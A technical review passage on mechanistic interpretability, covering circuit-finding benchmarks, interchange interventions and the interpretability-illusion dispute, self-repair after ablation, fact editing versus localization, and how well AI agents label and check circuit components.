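The parsing step matched the network on every test formula if the order of the two variables in a clause didn't count. Replacing the first layer with this step changed the final answer on no more than 4.2% of formulas. (All the error rates here are upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.)

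The researchers compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simple one, each neuron fires if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The more complicated one uses decision trees, because certain neurons become less active when some assignments satisfy the formula. The simple description got the state of at least one neuron wrong on 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the decision trees. But when the researchers used the descriptions to set the neurons' activations, the simple one changed the network's answer on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the decision trees.

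Someone who checked only the output would therefore prefer the description that predicts the neurons' firing less accurately. One firing neuron can determine the answer, so mistakes about the others often don't change it. The low output errors also depended on setting every firing neuron to a high value. Without this amplification, the two descriptions changed the answer on 13.5% and 24.9% of formulas.

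Applying the axioms also requires deciding when two states count as equal. In a second case, Palumbo and colleagues checked an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. The explanation's middle step matched perfectly when states with the same effect on later computation counted as equal. It failed on every input when they instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place.

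### A benchmark for the methods

Researchers had usually evaluated new methods on their own choice of tasks and measures, which made the results hard to compare. The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set common tests for four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include IOI, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One track evaluates methods for finding circuits, and the other evaluates methods for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm.

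In the circuit track, each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If $f(k)$ is the sufficiency ratio for a circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that perform better, even if they outperform the full model. CMD measures the distance from the full model in either direction, so lower is better. A method whose circuits reached 120% of the model's logit difference at every size would have an excellent CPR of 1.2 but a CMD of 0.2. CMD is more relevant for explaining what a model does, because components that push against the right answer are part of the explanation.

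EAP-IG did best on average, and circuits made of edges did better than circuits made of whole components. Patching every edge individually, which EAP-IG only approximates, was not reliably better. It had the best CMD for IOI on GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.03 or less. The researchers suggest this may be because they could only run the slower method on fewer examples. This method also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

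The second track is closer to a test of labels, because it uses interchange interventions to check whether a particular variable is in a particular place. In multiple-choice questions, for example, one variable is the position of the right answer in the list. For this variable in Gemma 2 2B, DAS reached an average IIA of 79% across layers, compared with 56% for a method that selected ordinary dimensions of the activations and 48% for one that selected SAE features. DAS's lead is unsurprising, because it was the only method that learned its features by training on the proposed algorithm. But SAE features were generally no better than the ordinary dimensions, even though researchers train SAEs to find more meaningful units.

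Mueller and colleagues also used the benchmark to refine a role in the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the repeated name's position and its identity. When the researchers tried assigning each signal to whole heads, the best match put position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and identity in head 8.10. Assigning the signals to features within the heads gave an even better match. The label "S-inhibition" therefore covers at least two functions, and the heads contribute unequally to each.

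The proposed algorithm for addition was the one taught in school, with a variable for the carry. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama 3.1 8B got 95% of additions right, but even distributed alignment search (DAS) matched the predicted output on only 52% of these swaps on average and 66% in the best layer. Gemma 2 2B did no better than chance. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a form that these methods cannot find.

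Later work has improved some of the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that teams found better circuits by averaging several methods and by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between data samples. No method was best on both CPR and CMD. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training and raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70% in Llama, but a similar version did not improve on DAS for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible nonlinear maps can find variables that the model doesn't contain, so the higher scores need further checks.

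In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested a method that scores components in sets instead of one at a time. On the benchmark's public test set, its circuits scored better than a recent competitor's published circuits on CMD, necessity and task specificity. They also criticise the benchmark's scores for weighting circuits with 50 to 51% of the components as heavily as circuits with 1 to 2%, when the purpose is to find small circuits.

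### Networks with a known algorithm

Nobody can compare a proposed circuit in an ordinary language model with the true one, so researchers also build networks that carry out an algorithm they chose. One way to do this is to include interchange interventions in training. For example, the addition network would learn to output 9 for [1, 3, 5], but 14 when L3's value is replaced with its value from [4, 5, 6]. If training succeeds, the researchers know where $S_1$ is because they chose its location.

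Mueller and colleagues trained a network to solve the IOI task with a known circuit, following the earlier InterpBench project. This let them use the AUC to measure how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. The table compares these results with CMD scores for IOI on GPT-2.

| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (lower is better) | AUC on the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
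| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP, a simpler approximation | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The method with the best CMD on GPT-2 was worse than random at finding the known circuit. This shows that a method's faithfulness on one network doesn't reliably predict whether it will find the true edges in another. It doesn't prove that the method's GPT-2 circuit is wrong, since the networks differ and the method again had fewer examples.

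A method's failure on a known circuit is informative because the right answer is known, but its success is harder to generalise from. Mueller and colleagues note that the tasks in InterpBench are relatively simple because people design the circuits by hand. The designers also choose an algorithm they can describe and give each variable a specific location in the network. Ordinary training requires neither, so a language model may spread a variable over many components, develop backups like those in the IOI circuit, or solve the task in a way no analyst has thought of.

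## When does a role claim pass its tests and still fail?

Researchers infer a component's role from what they can read in its activations and from what happens when they remove, restore or replace those activations. These results can all be correct even if the label based on them is wrong.

### Information that later layers never receive

Like a feature's activity, a successful probe shows only that information is present. The probe can use any information in a component's activations, including information that the component's output weights don't pass on to later layers.

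Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 dimensions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. These dimensions are the nullspace of the layer's output matrix. In layer 8, they studied a direction that lay partly in the nullspace. The part in the nullspace separated IOI sentences by the order of their names much better than the part outside it. A probe could therefore learn the order of the names mostly from activity that the layer then discards.

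A probe can also learn to solve the task itself, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*, citing experiments from 2019. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the network learned.

### Self-repair after ablation

Later components can hide the effect of an ablation, as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit did. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect (DE), the amount its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

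$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, and replacing the head's output removes that entire effect. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation score alone would understate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average. The amount varied too much between tokens for a fixed correction to work, and on some tokens ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

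Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens it, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains is amplified. For a head whose output goes straight to the final stream,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

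If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

Components can also compensate for an ablation as a side effect of another function. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablating the name movers to the two negative name movers. These heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they suppress less when the name movers are ablated. Labelling them "backups" because of what they do after an ablation would misdescribe their normal role.

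An ablation with no effect is hard to interpret. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with two simple circuits, in which component A normally outputs 3 and component B comes later. In the first circuit, B subtracts whatever A outputs, so the total is always 0. In the second, B outputs 3 if A is ablated and nothing otherwise, so the total is always 3. Ablating A changes neither total, although A normally supplies all of the second circuit's output and none of the first's.

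### Causes that no single ablation reveals

With a backup, one cause keeps another from acting. Two causes can also act at the same time, each strong enough to produce the effect alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons, one detecting geography terms and the other political terms, that both activate a component that predicts country names. Suppose either neuron alone raises the component's activation to 0.95, and both together raise it to 0.97. Ablating either one lowers the activation by only 0.02, so a search that ablates one neuron at a time would miss both.

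Ablating two redundant components together would reveal them, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Mueller recommends using more varied inputs, such as texts about geography that don't mention politics, and activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. Nobody knows how often the problem arises. Mueller acknowledges that no study has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also expects that the effects of several causes will often add up, in which case ablating each one has a measurable effect.

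An effect can also fail to carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and ducking saves the hiker. The boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. In the same way, component A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. A circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the output will then leave out A, even though A helps produce an intermediate step.

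Mueller found a gap in a circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit contained a "succession" feature with no inputs, so it didn't show how the model computed that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the next token. The new circuit led from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. This supported the label but also showed that the feature responds mainly to numerical succession, which is narrower than the label.

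### Swaps that open an unused route

Makelov and colleagues showed that an interchange intervention can succeed even when the network never uses the swapped direction on real inputs. A change in the output shows that later layers respond to the swap, but not that they use the direction when there is no intervention.

Here is a simplified version of their example. A network outputs its input $x$, which reaches the output by a route that bypasses a layer of two neurons. The first neuron, $h_1$, equals $x$, but its outgoing weight is zero. The second, $h_2$, has an outgoing weight of 2 but is 0 on every input. The output is

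$$y=x+0\cdot h_1+2h_2$$

The layer contributes nothing. Now run the network on $x=1$ and copy in activations from its run on $x=5$.

| What is copied from the run on 5 | Neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both neurons | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Only the direction (0.71, 0.71) | (3, 2) | 5 |

The two runs differ by (4, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2), and adding it to (1, 0) gives (3, 2). The output becomes 5, as if the diagonal stored $x$. The swap moves the information from the first neuron, which has no influence, to the second, which has influence but normally carries no information.

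The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in layer 8's MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names in IOI sentences. On test sentences with new names and templates, swapping along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the nullspace part of the direction, the swap reduced it by only 13.5%. Swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased the logit difference. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned.

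DAS also found a direction in the residual stream that passed these checks. Swapping activations along it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, enough to reverse the model's preference. The effect was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name movers cannot read. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for such searches because nothing at that token position can bypass it.

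### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call a result like the one in the MLP an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these cases as facts about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion also rejects correct directions. In the original example, the bypass is a third neuron in the same layer, with an outgoing weight of 1, and swapping that neuron is clearly the right intervention. When they removed the nullspace part of its direction and repeated the swap, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. But they did not rescale the remaining direction to length one, as a swap along a direction requires. With that correction, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. The illusory diagonal also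 passes, because only one combination of the three neurons affects the output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network, but the reason is that both pass.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in that example, since rotating the axes turns the illusory direction into the correct one. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. The test works in the two-neuron version above, which keeps the bypass outside the layer, as a transformer does. Removing the nullspace part of the diagonal leaves only the second neuron, and swapping that neuron has no effect.

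Wu and colleagues also object that swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. A halved logit difference can mean very little, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because several components often contribute to one signal. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. Swapping along a learned direction in any single layer-8 head changed the answer 0% of the time, even for heads 8.6 and 8.10, which their other tests identified as the most important in that layer for the order of the names.

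Their strongest objection is to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training each direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. DAS may therefore have learned only to produce the other fact's answer, which would reveal little about how the model stores facts. The IOI experiment doesn't have this problem because it used separate test sentences.

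Tanyel and Ayvaz have since offered a way to measure the disagreement. They prove that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. In the two-neuron example, swapping along one diagonal changes the output by +4 and swapping along the other changes it by −4, so swapping both neurons changes it by 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

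DAS is usually trained to find directions that produce the desired answer as strongly as possible, so it tends to find such parts. In one sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on the direction it found in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as swapping the whole state, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute its lead to this excess.

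Swapping the whole activation is therefore a useful check on any learned direction. A zero effect could also mean that the layer carries two opposing signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because they expect to find such pairs in every MLP layer between two communicating components. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not settle whether an unusual input, like an intervention, could also activate the unused route. Until someone finds such an input, success along the route shows what an intervention can make the model do, but is poor evidence for a label that describes how the model normally works.

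### Finding a fact and changing it

To support a claim about where a model stores something, researchers often edit that place and show that the model's behaviour changes. The best-studied case uses causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate facts. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. A denoising patch restores the original activations at one token across a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns.

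The early and middle MLP layers had large effects on average, so Meng and colleagues designed ROME, an editing method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one such layer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

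*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found almost no relationship between causal tracing effects at a layer and how well edits to that layer worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13).

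ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it.

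Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can activate an unused route, as in the two-neuron example, and so work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. They showed that ROME's edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction in the MLP's neurons. When they removed the nullspace part of those directions, the interventions almost completely stopped working.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrates this more directly. Earlier work had used probes to pick the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than the same edit at random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

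But the edit used the same activations as the probe, so it was likely to work badly wherever the probe did. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads then worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer, but editing 16 random heads often did too. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the all-layer fine-tuning, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

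Location still mattered somewhat, since the other 19 heads did worse. The heads chosen by probes also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. But if several unrelated heads can each control a behaviour after training, controlling it through one head is not evidence that the model normally uses that head to produce it. The study covers one model and one behaviour, though the problem could arise wherever researchers train an edit to succeed.

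Knowing the mechanism may still help with a harder task than changing one answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that extract it for the answer. It reports that causal tracing and a similar method select more of the extraction components, which have large effects on the logits, so the resulting edits are less robust. An edit that survives rephrased questions and attempts to recover the old fact would therefore be better evidence of where the fact is stored than one that only changes the answer.

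### Moving a role to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied several kinds of evidence to the same attention heads. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all tuned to follow instructions, and five kinds of simple problems: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Each head or set of heads faced four tests:

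1. **Necessity:** does zeroing its output damage one kind of problem more than the others?
2. **Decodability:** can a simple probe read the kind of problem, or the operation requested, from its activations?
3. **Repair:** after the ablation, does restoring its original activations in the same prompt undo the damage?
4. **Transfer:** does moving its activations to a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the original operation there?

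The last and most demanding test is to move a head's activations from a source prompt to a target prompt. Suppose the source asks for the time three hours after 9:00, and the target asks for the time three hours before 9:00. If the head carries the instruction to add, the move should change the target's answer from 6:00 to 12:00.

The results for clock times in Qwen looked promising. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less probable. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486 nats. Restoring the activations of the leading head, head 0.0, at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% at the answer's positions. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question, which is when one would expect the head to select an operation.

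Moving this head's activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, as expected if the head transferred addition. But Quirke found a larger rise, 1.338 nats, after moving activations between prompts that asked for the same operation, where there was no change of operation to transfer. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers also rose, including ones in an impossible format. The head was carrying general information about the source prompt, such as its numbers or format, which is unsurprising because a first-layer head's only input is the token embeddings.

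Other heads that were necessary, readable and repairable from the prompt had little effect on the source answer, or lowered it.

| Model and problem | Head | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

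Qwen's head 23.12 seems to support whatever answer the model is producing, although the first test made it look specific to arithmetic. In that test, it had the largest selective effect on the log-probability of right answers to arithmetic problems, which might suggest the label "arithmetic head". Restoring the head at the answer's positions repaired all the damage from ablation, while restoring it at the prompt's positions repaired only 2%. When Quirke let the model generate answers, ablating the selected heads, whose effect came mostly from 23.12, reduced exact matches by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 points on other problems.

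Quirke also tested problems that combine operations, such as $(a\pm b)\times c$. In Qwen, a direction in the residual stream clearly separated addition from subtraction in the first step. Adding that direction to switch the operation produced the intended answer in none of 32 attempts each way (the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 10.9%). But one of the two switches hardly affected the model, so its failure is less informative. The intervention also never succeeded on a variant that ended in addition instead of multiplication.

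These results show that a head can pass the first three tests without passing the fourth, but not that transfer generally fails. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem received the full set of transfer controls, and the main transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. Each kind of problem had just 25 prompts with fixed templates. The necessity test also relied on zero ablation, which can itself disturb the model.

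The transfer test may also have been unable to detect a portable role even if one existed. Quirke found that a similar intervention could carry a known task into a prompt that didn't specify one, raising success from 27% to 80%. But the intervention had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is how the heads were tested. In a small model trained from scratch, an intervention did override the prompt's task, raising success from 4% to 94%, but in only one of three training runs. Both checks changed directions in the residual stream rather than the output of attention heads.

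Even a perfectly sensitive transfer test could reject a correct label, because a component may perform its role only in combination with others. Suppose a model adds only when two heads both signal addition. Each head would pass the necessity and repair tests, but moving one head's activations into a subtraction prompt would not make the model add, because the other head would still signal subtraction. In some cases Quirke moved the activations of five heads together, which makes this explanation less likely there but doesn't exclude it for larger groups or for groups that include MLP layers.

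How much a failed transfer matters therefore depends on the label. If a head "carries the instruction to add", its activations should favour addition in a new prompt, so the failure counts against that label, at least for that head alone. The label "needed while the model reads questions about clock times" doesn't imply that the activations would have this effect, and the ablation and repair results are enough to support it.

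## Can AI agents assign and check labels?

Testing roles by hand is slow because researchers have to invent prompts, run interventions and read the results for every component. Even the smaller job of grouping and naming the features in an attribution graph, a diagram that traces one answer through a model's features, can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini do this job for 3 to 61 cents per graph. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the model's groups and the human groups both scored about 82% on a detection test. A language model wrote the descriptions for both sets of groups, so the test compared only the groupings.

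*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of automatic and human labels for eight groups of neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic labels predicted what the groups respond to about as well as the human labels did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and predicted the groups' effects on the output better (0.81 and 0.65). But the method generates several candidate labels and keeps the highest-scoring one, an advantage the human labels didn't have.

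In both methods, the language model only summarises results that a fixed procedure has collected. An agent also decides which experiments to run.

### How an agent labels a head

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They give it a circuit that researchers have already found, and it studies one component at a time:

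1. The agent receives 20 prompts for the task, along with the component's attention patterns and the tokens its output promotes on ten of them.
2. It writes three to five hypotheses about the component's role.
3. It requests experiments that could separate the hypotheses, including activation patching, and writes new prompts for them.
4. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the results.
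5. The agent revises its hypotheses and repeats the process until it settles on a description.

Claude then groups the components whose descriptions suggest the same function.

One run examined head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. The agent noticed that the head attends from the final "to" to the person who isn't giving anything. This could mean that the head responds to giving, to any action, or to the name that comes first. To find out, the agent tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", reversed the order of the names in other prompts, and added a third person. It concluded that the head identifies the recipient of an action when the recipient is a person, but not when it is a company.

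The agent also concluded that the head encodes structure rather than a name's identity. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' evidence that the head copies whichever name it attends to. An agent's description can therefore resemble the published one and still make a doubtful claim about the mechanism.

### Grading the agent against published labels

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuit analyses.

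| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Name the indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | Complete "Chief Executive Officer" → "CE" with "O" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
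| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

A GPT-5 judge matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published roles for that circuit. The researchers also measured how well the agent's groups agreed with the published groups. For comparison, a one-shot system gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and prompted it to write a description straight away.

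The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, over 4.5 rounds. Both systems agreed with the published analyses often but not consistently, and the agent did no better overall than the one-shot system. Some of the agreement is easy to achieve because the greater-than circuit has only two published roles, one for its heads and one for its MLP layers.

Haklay and colleagues identify three problems with this kind of grading. One is that the published labels can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still fit the head's behaviour on IOI sentences, but it doesn't describe what the head usually does.

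The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem. Forty of its heads are labelled "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the object in the requested box and copy it. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object their highest attention more than half the time. One head did this in 2% of cases. Another promoted a wrong object above all other tokens in 66% of cases. An agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

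The grade also doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer. The agent tested its ideas on new prompts, which the one-shot system couldn't do, but a lucky guess gets the same grade as a well-tested conclusion.

The third problem is that the answer may already be in the model's training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, without web access or experiments, it correctly listed all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analyses, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the transcripts alone. Claude didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but still guessed an algorithm much like the published one from a single example.

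### Does the agent use its evidence?

To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the IOI task. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$\text{result shown}=(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Corrupting the evidence made both systems do much worse once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, but hardly changed their accuracy below that level. The drop shows that they used the results, because corruption would have made little difference if Claude were simply reciting the published roles.

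The stability at lower noise could come from memory, or the original pattern may still have been visible. Suppose a head places 0.8 of its attention on "Mary", and the shuffle moves that weight to "store". At $\alpha=0.7$, "Mary" keeps about 0.24 and "store" receives about 0.56. In the next prompt, the misplaced weight falls on some other word, while the correct name again keeps 0.24. Comparing several prompts would therefore reveal the pattern even to an agent with no prior knowledge of the circuit.

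The decline at high noise doesn't rule out memory either. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed bad evidence over a correct memory. When the evidence is good, memory could help it choose the published interpretation over another that fits equally well.

### Swapping heads that share a role

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published labels. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swap the query and key matrices, which determine where a head looks (KQ). Separately, they swap the value and output matrices, which determine what it writes (OV). After each swap they compare the model's new next-token probabilities $Q$ with the original ones $P$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

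$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

This is zero if the swap changes nothing. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average over the two kinds of swap:

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the head scores

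$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$ scores 0.5, and a head with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$ scores −0.5. The table gives the average silhouette scores for five of the circuits.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
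| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published human groups score higher than random ones on every task, so they do reflect something about how the heads behave. The agent's groups score between the two, again with no consistent advantage over the one-shot system's. On the coloured objects task, even the published groups score only 0.02, so heads with the same published role are barely more interchangeable than heads with different ones.

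The swap test, like faithfulness and the other circuit criteria, cannot check the wording of a label, because the score depends only on which heads are grouped together. The distance can also be small because two heads hardly affect the output, which may make them look interchangeable whatever they do.

### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) avoids both memorised and mistaken labels by using networks built to run known programs. Its benchmark contains 84 small circuits from InterpBench, with 163 components whose roles follow from the programs. For example, in a circuit that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", an MLP layer marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks.

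The researchers' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention it codes itself. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, with at most three attempts in total. It then gives each component one of five tags, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", writes a description of its role, and infers what the whole circuit does. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the written answers, and the lower grade is used as the score.

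| Model running the agent | Correct tags | Quality of role descriptions (0–1) | Circuit's task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention heads, and 43 components are tagged as "aggregators" (32) or "routers" (11). If those tags belong only to heads, calling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a "mapper", the most common tag, would be right 64% of the time. The written descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.6 on them.

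The three stronger models rarely proposed hypotheses that went beyond their observations. Their testing was more often the problem. One agent, for example, hypothesised that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but planned a test that didn't examine the combining. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Removing the testing stage lowered Claude's success at identifying the circuit's task from 75% to 65%, and Gemini's from 83% to 69%.

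Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. An agent's correct description of what a circuit does is therefore weak evidence that the agent examined how the circuit works. Barez and colleagues add that current mechanistic tools have not clearly helped interpretability agents perform better.

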